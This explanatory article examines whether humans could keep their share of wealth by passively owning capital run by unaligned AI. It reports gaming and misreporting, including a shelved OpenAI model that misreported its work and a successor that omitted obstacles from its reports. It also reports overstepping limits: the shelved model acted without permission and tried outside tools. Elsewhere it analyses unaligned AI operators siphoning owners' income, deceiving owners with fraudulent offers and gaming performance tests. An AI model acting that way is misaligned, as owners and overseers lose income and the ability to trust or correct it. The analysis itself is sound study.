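# Passive capital ownership as a way to earn market returns despite an alignment tax

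## The alignment tax and the proposal to own capital instead of competing

Passive capital ownership means holding broad claims on capital that others operate, without trying to beat the market. Capital is anything that yields an income and can be owned, such as company shares, computer chips, power stations or land. Many people who save for a pension already own capital this way through an index fund, which holds every asset on a list in proportion to its market value. Some writing about advanced AI presents passive ownership as a possible answer to the worry that AI which serves people may turn out somewhat less productive than AI which does not. People who rely on the AI that serves them might then fall a little further behind each year, without any war or coup, until they own a negligible part of the world. The proposal is that they own a slice of all capital instead of competing, and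 so earn the market return (the average return on all capital, weighted by value) no matter who operates it.

The argument distinguishes the owner of capital, who holds the legal claim to it and its income, from the operator, the person, firm or AI system that decides from day to day how to use it. If a farmer rents a field, the landlord is the owner and the farmer is the operator. An AI is aligned if it acts on behalf of the people it is meant to serve, and unaligned otherwise. An unaligned AI need not be hostile. It might run a profitable factory and spend the proceeds on ends that no human chose. The human share, written $h$, is the fraction of all wealth held by humans and the AI aligned with them.

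### What safety costs

The alignment tax is the output that people give up when they use aligned AI instead of the most productive AI available. It ranges from 0%, where aligned AI is equally productive, to 100%, where nobody knows how to build an aligned system that can do the job. One reason to expect a tax above 0% is that a system that waits for a person's approval works more slowly than one that doesn't. Another is that a cautious system passes up some profitable actions.

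OpenAI incurred an alignment tax in the autumn of 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that on 28 September the company said it had shelved the model, planned for October, because it did not meet OpenAI's safety and alignment standards. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of the Wall Street Journal's story, reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without human help. But it was worse at telling users truthfully what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with work without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that may have been unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off", and described the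 difficulty as keeping a model within its limits without making it lazy when it meets an obstacle. According to the Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*, the Wall Street Journal judged that major developers rarely shelve a model on safety grounds.

OpenAI ended the seven-week gap on 17 November by releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, which it presents as its most capable model for complex professional projects, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The company had also paused training of its most capable systems for a time, and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. OpenAI wrote in its safety report for the release, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when describing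 their own work.

So a developer did temporarily give up a more capable product for safety. Nobody has published what the shelved model would have earned, so the episode can't be used to estimate the alignment tax as a percentage. It was also a delay, which is quite different from a handicap that recurs every year, as the arithmetic below shows.

### Copying the competitor

A modest handicap might not matter to people who start out with nearly everything. The reason comes from *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers the claim that, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Flexible influence, such as money, is influence that is useful for many different goals. "Stealing" here means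 imitation.

Suppose humans control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. The humans can split into 99 coalitions with 1% each, and each coalition can have an aligned AI working for it. Whatever the unaligned AI does to increase its share, such as building chip plants or trading commodities, the aligned AIs can also do for their humans. No coalition expects to do worse than the unaligned AI, so humans expect to end up with 99% of future resources. They might do better, since the coalitions could also cooperate to shut the unaligned AI down. The example assumes that neither side can simply destroy the other. A hidden AI that had 1% of the world's resources and could kill everyone would not need to increase its share first.

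In the comments under the post, Wei Dai objected that the plan requires an aligned AI to do two incompatible things. To be safe, it should defer to its user's wishes, including the user's mistakes. To keep up with an unaligned rival, it has to pursue long-term plans that the user may be unable to understand, and so unable to copy. Christiano replied that he had broader wishes in mind than Dai supposed, such as "make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control". Dai still doubted that such wishes could count as short-term preferences. Either way, an AI can fall behind merely by respecting what a fallible person wants, and this source of the alignment tax is unrelated to the quality of the technology.

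Now put a tax into the example. Humans hold 99% of wealth and, using aligned AI, grow it at 10% a year. The unaligned AI holds 1% and grows it at 11%. If both sides reinvest everything, their growth rates are simply their output per unit of wealth, so this is an alignment tax of one-eleventh, or about 9% of output. With continuous compounding the two fortunes are level when

$$99\,e^{0.10t} = e^{0.11t}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = \frac{\ln 99}{0.11 - 0.10} \approx 460 \text{ years.}$$

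The human share falls slowly at first, to about 97% after a century and 83% after three. By year 600 it is down to 20%, and by about year 920 the two sides have swapped their starting shares. Dividing into coalitions does not help, because every coalition grows at 10%. Humans can copy every part of the rival's strategy except its use of the more productive AI.

The humans of year 460 are extremely rich in absolute terms. At 10% a year, their wealth has grown by a factor of roughly $10^{20}$, a number so implausible that the example is useful only as an illustration of compounding. Their relative position has worsened, however, because half of the decisions about what to do with the world's resources now belong to something that does not share their aims. This loss matters to someone who cares about the long-run future, as Christiano did in framing the assumption, but need not matter to someone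 who cares only about living standards.

The 460-year figure is also less reassuring than it seems, because the time to parity is $\ln 99$ divided by the gap in growth rates. A gap of five points shortens it to 92 years. If AI speeds up the whole economy tenfold, so that the rates are 100% and 110%, the same proportional tax leads to parity in 46 years.

The effect of a safety delay depends on whether it recurs. Suppose, as a harsh assumption, that a seven-week hold like OpenAI's stopped human wealth from growing at all while the unaligned AI's wealth kept growing at the same 10% a year. Humans would end up about 1.4% poorer than otherwise, and their share would fall from 99% to 98.99% and stay there. If the delay happened every year, human wealth would grow about 1.4 percentage points a year more slowly than the AI's, and the two would be equal after about 335 years.

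### Owning the competitor

Humans who cannot copy the more productive AI might invest in it instead. In its simplest form, the proposal is to hold claims on whatever is most productive, including capital that unaligned AI operates, and collect the income. An owner with 100 units of capital gets 10 a year from an aligned operator, while an unaligned operator produces 11 with the same capital. If competition or contract forces the unaligned operator to hand over nearly all of the 11, the owner does better than any coalition in the example, and the alignment tax no longer reduces the owner's return.

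A second attraction of the proposal bears on Dai's objection. Shareholders can receive dividends without understanding a company's strategy, so human slowness or error in judging complicated plans matters much less.

Even at this stage, an owner can earn more than 10% and still see the human share fall, because the share depends on how fast both sides accumulate capital, from fees as well as returns. The operator can save whatever it keeps, and a small fraction of the income on 99% of the world's capital is large compared with the remaining 1%. Hiring an unaligned AI also differs from giving it capital, since passive owners are supposed to give up control but keep their claim to the capital. Christiano said in the same exchange of comments that he was particularly worried about people giving their resources to some unaligned AI that seemed a good idea at the time.

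### Christiano's 2014 model

The idea that ownership alone can preserve a share of the world's resources predates the strategy-stealing post. Christiano (2014), in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, began with a model he called naïve and empirically untenable. In this model, the world's resources in one period come mostly from its resources in the previous period, and whoever controls the earlier resources by default controls what they produce. Christiano preferred to describe values as the holders, where a set of values controls a resource when somebody uses the resource in their service. If every holder reinvested everything, the world would grow and each holder's share would stay the same. If some holders consumed part of their wealth, their shares would shrink, and the patient holders would gradually come to own nearly everything.

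Christiano's impression, for which he gave no data, was that history does not fit this model, because the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago has had only a small and unpredictable effect on today's world. He explained that people have always been the most important resource, and that nobody who controls a share of the world now can control the people of the next generation. He saw four ways in which this made the model fail, and he argued that machine intelligence could undo each of them.

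Someone who owns 1% of the world's capital collects only about 0.3% of gross world product, because most of it goes to workers. If workers saved the same fraction of their income as capital owners, that person's share of capital would fall to about 0.62% by the time total wealth had doubled, and to less than 0.01% after ten doublings. Christiano then supposed that cheap machine intelligence drives human wages below subsistence, an outcome he thought inevitable, and desirable if people manage it properly. With machines doing the work, someone who owned 1% of the world's resources would own about 1% of the machines, and so would collect about 1% of labour income as well as 1% of the income from capital.

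Inheritance and mortality undermined the model. Children do not reliably share their parents' values, and a fortune that outlives its founder needs managers, whose aims always differ slightly from the founder's. These differences add up over several generations. Christiano argued that a machine intelligence could probably, eventually, have whatever values its owner or predecessor gave it, and that the same machine, or copies of it, could manage a fortune indefinitely.

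The remaining obstacle was redistribution, since states tax or confiscate large fortunes. His answer here was more speculative: machines that are as persuasive and seem as sympathetic as humans may well win political representation, at least in some states. If 1% of those machines share a given owner's values, he saw no particular reason to expect politics to make those values rarer.

He also addressed the objection that owners never capture everything their property produces. Some losses are never recovered by anyone. If the world grows by 2% a year and 1% of everything is destroyed at random, it is really growing at 1%, and shares do not change. Other losses are someone else's gain, and a position that lets its owner collect such gains is another kind of capital. A shrewd owner with a given percentage of the world's resources will hold the same percentage of those positions, and will gain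 from others as much as they lose to them. This applies the logic of an index fund to all the world's resources.

Only the answer about wages still fully applies in a world with an alignment tax. It requires the machines' earnings to reach the owner, whatever the machines want. The answers about heirs and managers depend on owners being able to set a machine's values, but when the most productive AI is unaligned, owners cannot do this, or can do it only by giving up productivity. The political answer may even reverse, since the newly represented machines could vote to take wealth away from human owners if few of them share human values. Christiano called his conclusion plausible "though very far from certain", and he saw the transition as the dangerous moment, when much of the influence might pass to machines with alien values before shares settled. Passive owners would go through that transition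 with an unaligned AI as their manager, and it would have its own uses for the money.

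## How competition among operators equalises returns to owners

An unaligned operator that has its own uses for money will pass income on to owners only if it has to. Supporters of passive ownership claim that it does have to, because it needs capital. An AI can't make chips without the use of a chip plant, however well it could run one. If people own the plants, the AI must offer them at least as much as any other operator would.

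### Lending, leasing and buying shares

An owner with 100 to invest can lend it to an operator, which buys what it needs, pays interest at an agreed rate and returns the 100 at the end. At 11%, the lender receives 11 every year, and the operator bears the variation in profit. The lender still bears the risk that the operator loses too much to pay.

Someone who owns a machine can lease it out. The operator pays a fixed fee for its use and bears the risk that the products sell badly. The owner bears the risk that the machine wears out or that a better model makes it worthless, and the fee has to cover this loss of value. If a machine costs 100 and loses 20 in value over a year, its owner needs a year's fee of 31 to earn 11 after that loss.

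A shareholder owns part of the company that owns the plant. This gives no guaranteed return, only a claim on a share of what remains after the company has paid its suppliers, its lenders and its operator (here, its management). Competition among operators increases what remains, because a board can replace an AI manager that charges 3 with an equally good one that charges 2. Competition among investors sets the price of the shares. Suppose plant that cost 100 now brings in 22 a year for shareholders, and investors expect this to continue. If they can earn 11% elsewhere, they will bid the value of the company up to 200, and at that price a new buyer also earns 11%. The gain goes to the people who held the shares before the price rose.

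Shareholding gives an operator the most room to pursue its own aims. A lender can see whether the interest arrived, whereas a shareholder has to judge whether the profit left over should have been larger. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, points out that humans who own AI-run corporations won't be inclined to let company assets serve the AI's private goals. But the owners first have to notice the misuse, which is hard if the AI understands the accounts better than any auditor.

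Owners can switch between these contracts. If leases pay better than loans of equal risk, some lenders will start leasing, and the difference shrinks. Competition therefore equalises returns after adjusting for risk. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) call the risk-adjusted return needed to induce an investment its normal return, and they call anything above it rent. Rent in this sense is different from the fee on a leased machine. A share that pays 13 on average and a safe loan that pays 9 may both be paying their normal return, because the share is riskier.

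### How the bidding works

Ignoring risk, the owner's 100 of capital in the earlier example yields 11 a year under an unaligned operator and 10 under an aligned one, both after running costs. The alignment tax is therefore 1 a year.

Let $f(K)$ be the output that an operator gets from $K$ units of capital, and let $r$ be the yearly payment to the owner for each unit. The operator keeps $f(K) - rK$, so it gains from another unit as long as that unit adds more than $r$ to output. Economists call this addition the marginal product, written $f'(K)$. If one operator gets 0.11 from its last unit and another gets only 0.10, the better one can offer the other's owner 0.105, and both the owner and the new operator gain from the switch. Offers of this kind stop only when

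$$f_u'(K_u) = f_a'(K_a) = r,$$

where $u$ stands for unaligned operators and $a$ for aligned ones. An operator that would get less than $r$ even from its first unit runs no capital at all.

This is a standard result about competitive markets and does not depend on anything specific to AI. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models a competitive firm with constant returns, meaning that doubling the inputs doubles the output. The firm makes no pure profit, and capital earns its marginal product minus depreciation.

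Competition can also equalise returns to owners without an auction, though more slowly. *The market singularity*, an essay on how AI might transform the economy through trade, describes how markets select companies for the rate of return they give their owners or shareholders. An operator that keeps too much for itself finds it harder to raise money and shrinks, even if no owner ever compares it with its rivals. But this pressure helps any owner, so an unaligned AI with its own capital benefits as much as a pensioner does.

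### Many unaligned rivals

Now suppose many equally capable unaligned operators compete for the 100. An aligned operator might open the bidding at 9 a year, and unaligned operators might then offer 9.5 and 10.2. The aligned operators withdraw at that point because they lose money on any bid above 10. The unaligned operators keep outbidding one another until the owner receives 11 a year and the winner has only enough left to cover its running costs.

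Aligned operators attract no capital, so the economy loses no output to the alignment tax. An owner who insists on an aligned operator bears the tax alone, receiving 10 a year instead of 11. Somebody with a millionth of the world's capital can't noticeably change who runs the economy by accepting 9% less income. So each owner has a reason to choose an unaligned operator, even if all of them would prefer aligned AI to run the economy.

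*Malthusian Competition (not as bad as it seems)* makes this case most boldly. It compares two otherwise identical artificial general intelligences (AIs able to do nearly any work that people do). A human owns one and has programmed it to fulfil the owner's wishes as perfectly as possible. Nobody owns the other, which sells its services, in perfect competition with its peers, to humans who own all the capital. The paper postulates that there is no meaningful difference between the two. Given the assumptions, this is right for the owner's income, since both deliver 11. It is much less convincing for anything the owner cannot specify in a contract or check afterwards. An AI that fulfils its owner's wishes will avoid harms the owner never thought to forbid, but competing for customers gives the other AI no reason to do so. The paper also concedes that none of this matters if the machines kill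 everyone and take their property.

In principle, competition between two operators is enough to pass the return on capital to its owner, if they are equally good, do not collude, and can each run all the capital on offer. When operators differ, the owner's income depends on the second-best operator, because the best needs to offer only slightly more than the second-best can afford. If the best operator earns 11 from the capital, another unaligned operator earns 10.8 and the aligned ones earn 10, the owner receives about 10.8.

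The rivals also need enough capacity between them. Suppose a dozen unaligned operators can together run only 60 of the 100, and aligned operators run the other 40 and pay 10%. Any owner among those 40 would move for a little more than 10%, so no unaligned operator has to offer much above that to fill its share of the 60. Every owner earns about 10%, and the unaligned operators keep about 0.6 a year between them despite competing.

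Software might remove this shortage. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms that combine people with machines. In the model, firms can rent machines at a fixed cost per unit and copy them without limit, while the supply of each type of human is fixed. If AI operators are like those machines, their capacity can grow until they run all the capital that is worth running. But more copies do not necessarily mean more competition. A thousand copies of one unaligned AI that share the same goal have no reason to outbid each other, so for the owner they are effectively one operator. Owners would do better with two mediocre AIs whose aims conflict than with many copies of a far more capable one.

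Capital owners might also own the AI that operates their capital. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) treats AI as artificial labour, which does tasks that would otherwise need workers but which people can reproduce, accumulate and own like capital. In that model, each input earns its competitive price, and income from artificial labour counts as non-labour income, as does income from physical capital. An AI operator could then keep earnings for itself only if the law allowed it or if its legal owner could not make it hand them over.

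### A single unaligned operator

If there is only one unaligned operator, its competitors are all aligned and cannot pay more than 10. It offers 10.01 and keeps 0.99. Aligned operators still run no capital, so the economy still produces 11 and loses no output. But the owner earns almost the same income as if everyone had used aligned AI. The owner bears the alignment tax, which goes to the operator, who can save it.

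Aligned operators matter here even though nobody hires them, because the owner can threaten to use them instead. If researchers improve aligned AI so that it yields 10.5, the single operator has to raise its offer to just above 10.5. If there is no aligned AI, and the next best choice is a team of human managers who earn 4 from the same capital, the operator can offer 4.01 and keep 6.99. Passive owners who face a single dominant operator therefore gain from every reduction in the alignment tax. If many unaligned operators were competing for their capital, the same research would add nothing to their income.

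Owners are also in a weak position because there are many of them and they act separately. An operator without capital earns nothing, so if all owners bargained as one, they could negotiate over the 1 of extra output. They might split it evenly with the operator and get 10.5. Such a coalition is hard to hold together, because the operator can offer any single member 10.02 to leave while the others wait.

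A single operator may be hard to see behind many competing companies. For example, a thousand companies might run robots and compete fiercely for capital, but all license the same AI, whose developer charges 1 a year for every 100 of robots. The companies pay the robots' owners all they can, which is 10. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) separates these two kinds of income. In its simulation, robots are reproducible and earn a competitive return, while AI earns a rent on intellectual property that foreigners hold and can move between countries. Wossnig finds that a country importing its automation gradually loses ownership of capital to foreigners, and that a wealth tax on its own residents cannot capture the rent. Humanity as a whole loses nothing in this model because the foreigners are people, but it would lose the rent if the recipient were an unaligned AI.

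Owners can recover a rent by owning the company that collects it. In the paper on incomplete markets, households earn the return on productive capital plus whatever part of the automation rent domestic households own. Their return equals the return on productive capital only if that part is zero. Someone who owned both the robots and the AI developer would get 10 from the robots and 1 from the developer, which restores the total to 11. An index fund does this automatically if it includes the developer's shares, but some developers' shares aren't available to ordinary savers. Trammell and Patel point out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the sultan of Oman can get direct exposure to the AI company xAI, while American savers can't do so through a 401(k), an employer's pension account. Owners also can't recover rent this way from an AI that answers to nobody, because it has no shares to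 buy.

### Diminishing returns

So far we have assumed that each operator earns the same yield on every unit of capital. Usually, an operator uses its best opportunities first, so its yield falls as it takes on more capital. Suppose the first unit yields 11% under unaligned operators and 10% under aligned ones, and each further unit in either group yields 0.05 percentage points less than the one before. Operators within each group compete for capital, so they all pay owners the same rate.

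If all 100 units of capital went to unaligned operators, the last unit would yield only 6%, and its owner could earn 10% by moving it to an aligned operator. Capital therefore moves until the last unit on each side yields 8%, with 60 units under unaligned operators and 40 under aligned ones. The table compares this with an economy in which aligned AI is as productive as unaligned AI and both sides start at 11%.

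| | No alignment tax | Aligned AI one point less productive |
|---|---|---|
| Capital under unaligned operators | 50 | 60 |
| Capital under aligned operators | 50 | 40 |
| Yield of the last unit on each side | 8.5% | 8.0% |
| Total output a year | 9.75 | 9.30 |
| Paid to owners of capital | 8.50 | 8.00 |
| Left over on the unaligned side | 0.625 | 0.90 |
| Left over on the aligned side | 0.625 | 0.40 |

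The alignment tax now costs the economy 0.45 a year, and the owners of capital lose 0.50. All owners lose in proportion, including those who have never dealt with an aligned operator. The tax makes aligned operators bid less, so unaligned operators get capital more cheaply, and the unaligned side ends up better off than it would be without the tax. The amounts left over go to whoever controls what is scarce, such as good sites, customers or the operator's own skill. If people own the sites, they get that part too.

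An individual owner loses nothing by choosing an aligned operator here, since both kinds pay 8%. That holds at least until many others want the same and push the aligned yield below the unaligned one. This is the most comfortable of the three cases for humans, but it depends on how quickly returns diminish. If each further unit lowered the unaligned operators' yield by less than 0.01 percentage points, their hundredth unit would still yield more than the aligned operators' first, and aligned AI would attract no capital, as when returns don't diminish. A large enough alignment tax has the same effect. At the original rate of decline, aligned AI attracts no capital once its first unit yields less than 6%.

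Whether aligned AI keeps a large share of the economy probably depends on how much the alignment tax varies between jobs. *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023) gives a reason to think it varies a lot. Many catastrophe scenarios involve an AI that plans billions of years ahead, and nobody today would pay extra for that ability, so removing it costs almost nothing. On this view, aligned operators would keep the jobs where safety removes only things customers never wanted, and lose those where asking permission wastes valuable time.

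The claim that even a small alignment tax is intolerable assumes an efficient market, and the same essay predicts that the AGI market will be extremely inefficient in the near term. If so, aligned operators that yield 10 may survive for years alongside unaligned ones that yield 11, because customers are slow to switch or don't know the difference. But owners can't then count on receiving 11 either, because the competition that would drive aligned AI out of business is also what would make unaligned operators pay owners in full. A person who expects markets to be sluggish should therefore worry less about the alignment tax and also expect less from passive ownership as a remedy for it.

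### Equal advisers and AI wages

Scott Alexander sets out a version of the equal-returns argument in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, where he summarises an essay by L Rudolf L, who writes the blog No Set Gauge. The argument is that after the Singularity, when AI does all work, including founding companies, everyone will have access to roughly equally good AI investment advisers. Everyone will therefore earn the same rate of return, so the distribution of wealth will stay approximately fixed, though the economy may grow spectacularly. L Rudolf L considers this bleak because people who start with nothing could never catch up.

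This argument starts from the skill of owners, whereas the bidding argument starts from competition among operators. If operators have already bid returns to the same level, it hardly matters whether an adviser is good. If they haven't, good advisers will all recommend the same bargains, and their clients' purchases will raise the price until the bargains are gone. But Alexander and L Rudolf L are comparing humans with each other. When some investors are unaligned AIs, equal returns require an aligned adviser to be as good as the unaligned investor's own judgement, and the alignment tax may apply to advice as to any other work. An index fund avoids most of this problem, and Alexander recommends index funds. He thinks the upside of owning shares is so large that it would be silly to risk missing it by trying to pick winners.

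A reader commenting on L Rudolf L's essay, which also appeared as *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, objected that big companies with far more capital and talent do not reliably beat upstarts today. Google invented the transformer (the design behind today's language models), owned the AI laboratory DeepMind, built its own chips and had more cash than almost anyone, yet in the commenter's judgement it was behind OpenAI and Anthropic. The best reason to expect this to change is that talented people are scarce, hard to recognise and impossible to copy, while anyone with enough money could hire a copy of the best AI. This holds only if the owner of the best AI is willing to sell copies at a competitive price. Otherwise the developer captures the upstart's advantage as rent, which is what happens in Wossnig's simulation.

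Tom Davidson, who researches the effects of advanced AI, reached a similar conclusion by looking at income. His *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he calls very rough, responds to a paper arguing that humans could lose their influence step by step without any AI seizing power. Davidson accepts that people will stop earning wages, but argues that some, perhaps a small fraction, will still own capital that generates significant income, and that superhuman AI can invest it for them, "absent sabotage from misaligned AI". If AIs earn no wages, all income is capital income and goes to humans. If they do earn wages, competition may push these down to subsistence, because it is quick to make more computing power and run more AIs on it. If AI wages stay well above subsistence, humans can tax them at more than 50%.

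For an AI, subsistence means the cost of the computing power it runs on. Suppose an unaligned operator earns 13 on 100 of capital before running costs and needs 2 for computing. Competition pushes its wage down to 2, which it spends on computing, and the owner gets 11. If people own the chips, the 2 also goes to humans. This is the earlier case of many unaligned rivals, described as a labour market.

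A commenter objected that, by the same reasoning, no company could ever grow, because competition would make its expenses equal to its revenue. The commenter argued that some AIs would earn more than they cost to run, invest the difference, and build lasting advantages. Davidson replied that at the absolute limit an AI can save nothing. He conceded that wages probably won't sit exactly at the limit, just as human wages historically did not, though he thinks they might be pretty close. Nobody can yet measure how far wages would exceed running costs. A small excess would matter little over a decade, but much more if an AI with a tiny fortune saved it for centuries.

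Davidson also sees no reason why competition should push towards AIs owning capital. He argues that a person can compete perfectly well by letting AI make as much money as possible without oversight or any need to check in. This answers Dai's worry about AI that must defer to a fallible user, but it assumes that the owner receives the proceeds, and an owner who exercises no oversight would be least likely to find out if some were missing.

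In the same notes, Davidson constructs the most convincing opposing story he can, in which people who want to compete have to deploy superintelligent AIs that give them a tiny bit of value and siphon more than 99% towards what the AIs want. In the bidding example, an owner who knows what each operator pays will never accept less than an aligned operator offers, so even a single unaligned operator can keep no more than the alignment tax, which is 9% of output at a tax of 9%. For it to keep 99%, aligned AI and every other alternative would have to be less than a hundredth as productive, or owners would have to be unaware of what they were losing. Davidson's story relies on owners being unaware, since most people in it prefer AIs that play down the risks, and the minority that uses truthful ones shrinks over time.

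### What the mechanism requires

The bidding can make operators pay owners only if humans hold most of the capital when it begins and the law keeps enforcing their claims, because an operator that can keep the plant without paying has no need to bid for it. The law must be enforced even against operators far more capable than the owners, and however large the fortunes become. One of Alexander's own doubts is that AI may change the world so thoroughly that normal property relations lose all meaning. He also thinks it fairly likely that voters, faced with immortal and unemployed plutocrats, would tax capital heavily enough to level fortunes over time. In that case operators would still pay the owner 11, but the state would take part of it.

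Owners also have to choose sensibly among offers from bidders that are smarter than they are. A persuasive operator can win with a poor offer by making it look like the best one. It could promise a return of 12, pay it for three years out of the owner's own capital, and then fail, as human fraudsters do. Holding a broad fund limits the damage from any single fraud, but somebody still has to decide which companies the fund should include and whether their accounts are true.

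An unaligned AI operator that has grown rich still has reason to bid for other people's capital. As long as another unit of capital adds 11% of its value to output, the AI gains from renting that unit at any rate below 11%, however much it already owns. Its wealth reduces owners' income only when returns to capital diminish, and then the extra capital lowers the yield for everyone, including the AI.

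Finally, capital has to be free to move to whoever can use it best, and respect for property rights doesn't guarantee that. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a dual economy in which transformative AI respects human property rights over physical capital and both sides accumulate capital in parallel. Humans keep everything they own, but the old human economy's share gradually vanishes. People keep combining their machines with human thinking, helped at most by AI as a tool, so human-owned capital never reaches the more productive operators. If human-run plants yielded 4% and AI-run plants 11%, competition would not close the gap, because no AI would be bidding for the human plants. Laws against leasing to AI could produce this result, as could owners' reluctance to deal with AI or a decision by the AIs to trade only among themselves.

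## How an owner's share of total wealth changes

Bidding among operators determines how much income an owner receives in a year. The owner's share of total wealth also depends on how much everybody else earns and how much each side saves. The equation used here to connect these quantities is this reference's own, not a published result. It is only bookkeeping, so the size of each term has to come from evidence.

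### Deriving the share equation

Let $H$ be the wealth of humans and of the AI aligned with them, and $U$ the wealth of unaligned AI. Unaligned AI earns a return $r$ a year on the capital it owns. Humans may earn less because of leakage, which happens when unaligned operators keep part of what human-owned capital produces and add it to their own savings. The leakage rate, $\varphi$, is this yearly loss as a fraction of human wealth. Humans may also face a return gap, $\delta$, which covers every shortfall that does not end up in unaligned hands, such as the output they forgo by using a less productive aligned AI. Finally, both sides spend. Humans consume or give up a fraction $c_H$ of their wealth each year, and unaligned AI a fraction $c_U$ of its own. So

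$$\frac{dH}{dt} = (r - \varphi - \delta - c_H)\,H, \qquad \frac{dU}{dt} = (r - c_U)\,U + \varphi H.$$

The leakage $\varphi H$ appears twice, as a loss to humans and as a gain to unaligned AI. The return gap appears only once.

A share grows at the growth rate of the part minus the growth rate of the whole. Call the two sides' growth rates $g_H$ and $g_U$. Total wealth grows at their average, weighted by $h$ and $1-h$, which gives

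$$\frac{1}{h}\frac{dh}{dt} = g_H - \big[h\,g_H + (1-h)\,g_U\big] = (1-h)(g_H - g_U).$$

The first growth rate is $g_H = r - \varphi - \delta - c_H$. Dividing the equation for $U$ by $U$ gives the other, $g_U = r - c_U + \varphi\,h/(1-h)$, because $H/U = h/(1-h)$. When we subtract one from the other, $r$ cancels and the two leakage terms add up to $\varphi/(1-h)$. Writing $s = c_H - c_U$ for the spending gap, and multiplying through by $1-h$, we get

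$$\frac{1}{h}\frac{dh}{dt} = -\big[\varphi + (1-h)(\delta + s)\big].$$

The left side is the yearly percentage change in the human share. Leakage lowers it by its full amount, whereas the return gap and the spending gap are multiplied by $1-h$, the share that unaligned AI already holds. If humans owned everything, a less capable aligned AI would leave them poorer than they could have been but would not lower their share. At a human share of 99%, a return gap of one percentage point lowers the share by only a hundredth of a percent a year.

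Because $r$ cancels, a boom that raises everyone's return equally does not affect the share. A boom does affect the share if the gaps grow with it, as they would if aligned AI always produced 9% less than its rival.

Whether a loss belongs in $\varphi$ or in $\delta$ depends on what happens to the money afterwards. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents divert some of their computing capacity to an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without solving the problem it was meant to measure. The agent values the score, but the capacity is used up and the agent owns no more than before. In an economy that also had unaligned owners, this loss would belong in the return gap. If the agent instead used the capacity to earn money in its own account and invested that money, the loss would be leakage.

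Economists have broken down changes in wealth inequality in a similar way. Lieberknecht and Vermeulen (2025) use a version of the Solow growth model, in which people save a fixed fraction of their income and turn it into capital. One saver represents the rich and another everyone else. In the short run, the change in the top wealth share depends partly on the saving rate of the rich relative to that of the whole economy. Blanchet (2022), in *Uncovering the Dynamics of the Wealth Distribution*, studied American wealth since 1962 and found that higher saving at the top did most to raise the share of the richest 1% since the 1980s, followed by higher returns, mainly capital gains, and then by more unequal wages. So the spending gap and the return gap have both changed actual wealth shares. His model also includes inheritance, marriage and chance. The share equation omits these, and it omits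 wages on the assumption that AI does nearly all the work.

### Four cases

Suppose humans start with 99% of all wealth. The table shows the effect of each term on its own. For the last column, the return $r$ is 11%, unaligned AI spends nothing, and humans spend nothing except in the third row.

| | Share after 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years | Years until the share is 50% | Human wealth after 100 years, as a multiple of today's |
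|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All terms zero | 99% | 99% | 99% | never | 60,000 |
| Return gap of 1% | 98% | 97% | 93% | 460 | 22,000 |
| Spending gap of 4% | 93% | 64% | 3% | 115 | 1,100 |
| Leakage of 1% | 60% | 36% | 13% | 68 | 22,000 |

When all the terms are zero, nobody's share of total wealth changes. Supporters of passive ownership hope for this, and it is roughly what happens when many unaligned rivals bid returns up to the full 11. Trammell and Patel reach the same result for people alone. If everyone faced the same tax rate, saved at the same rate, earned the same interest and suffered no shocks after full automation, income inequality would stabilise, but at a Gini coefficient (where 0 is perfect equality and 1 is the maximum) of perhaps 0.95, against 0.63 for the most unequal country on record. We can therefore infer little about any particular person's share from a constant human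 share.

In the earlier example, growth at 10% against 11% is a return gap of 1%, which leads to parity after about 460 years. A spending gap has the same effect, so a gap of 4% leads to parity in a quarter of the time, about 115 years. However, this assumes that humans keep spending 4% of their wealth however rich they become. With $r$ at 11%, their wealth and spending would both be about 3,000 times larger after 115 years. If they instead kept their spending at its initial level, about 4 a year out of a starting wealth of 99, their share would fall only to about 98.4% and then stay there.

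This second version fits Christiano's argument for leaving impatience out of the main analysis. He proposed counting only people's preferences about the long term. He argued that if unaligned AI cares more about the distant future than people do, it gains a one-time advantage, but the basic dynamics stay the same. Wei Dai replied that a one-time loss could still mean losing much of the universe's potential value if people would, on reflection, want to give the long term more weight. The arithmetic supports Christiano as long as people set aside a fortune and leave it alone, but contradicts him if each generation spends a fixed fraction of its inheritance.

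### Why leakage does the most harm at the start

If 1% of human wealth leaks to unaligned AI each year, the human share of the world's wealth falls to half in about 68 years. A 1% return gap takes almost seven times as long, even though human wealth grows at the same rate in both cases. Leakage is faster because it adds to the AI's wealth, while a return gap transfers nothing. Unaligned AI starts with 1 unit of wealth and humans with 99, so a 1% leak transfers 0.99 units in the first year and nearly doubles the AI's wealth.

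When humans hold 99% of total wealth, leakage lowers their share 100 times as fast as a return gap of the same size. At a share of 50%, leakage lowers it twice as fast, and when humans own almost nothing, the two lower it at about the same rate.

For human owners as a group, a sole unaligned operator is therefore worse than an aligned one. In the earlier example, the unaligned operator keeps 0.99 a year on 100 of capital and leaves the owner 0.01 better off than an aligned one would. But if every human owner accepts the unaligned operator and it saves what it keeps, the human share falls to half in about 69 years. If they all refuse, it takes 460 years. Each owner still has a small reason to accept, even though the human share falls faster when they all do.

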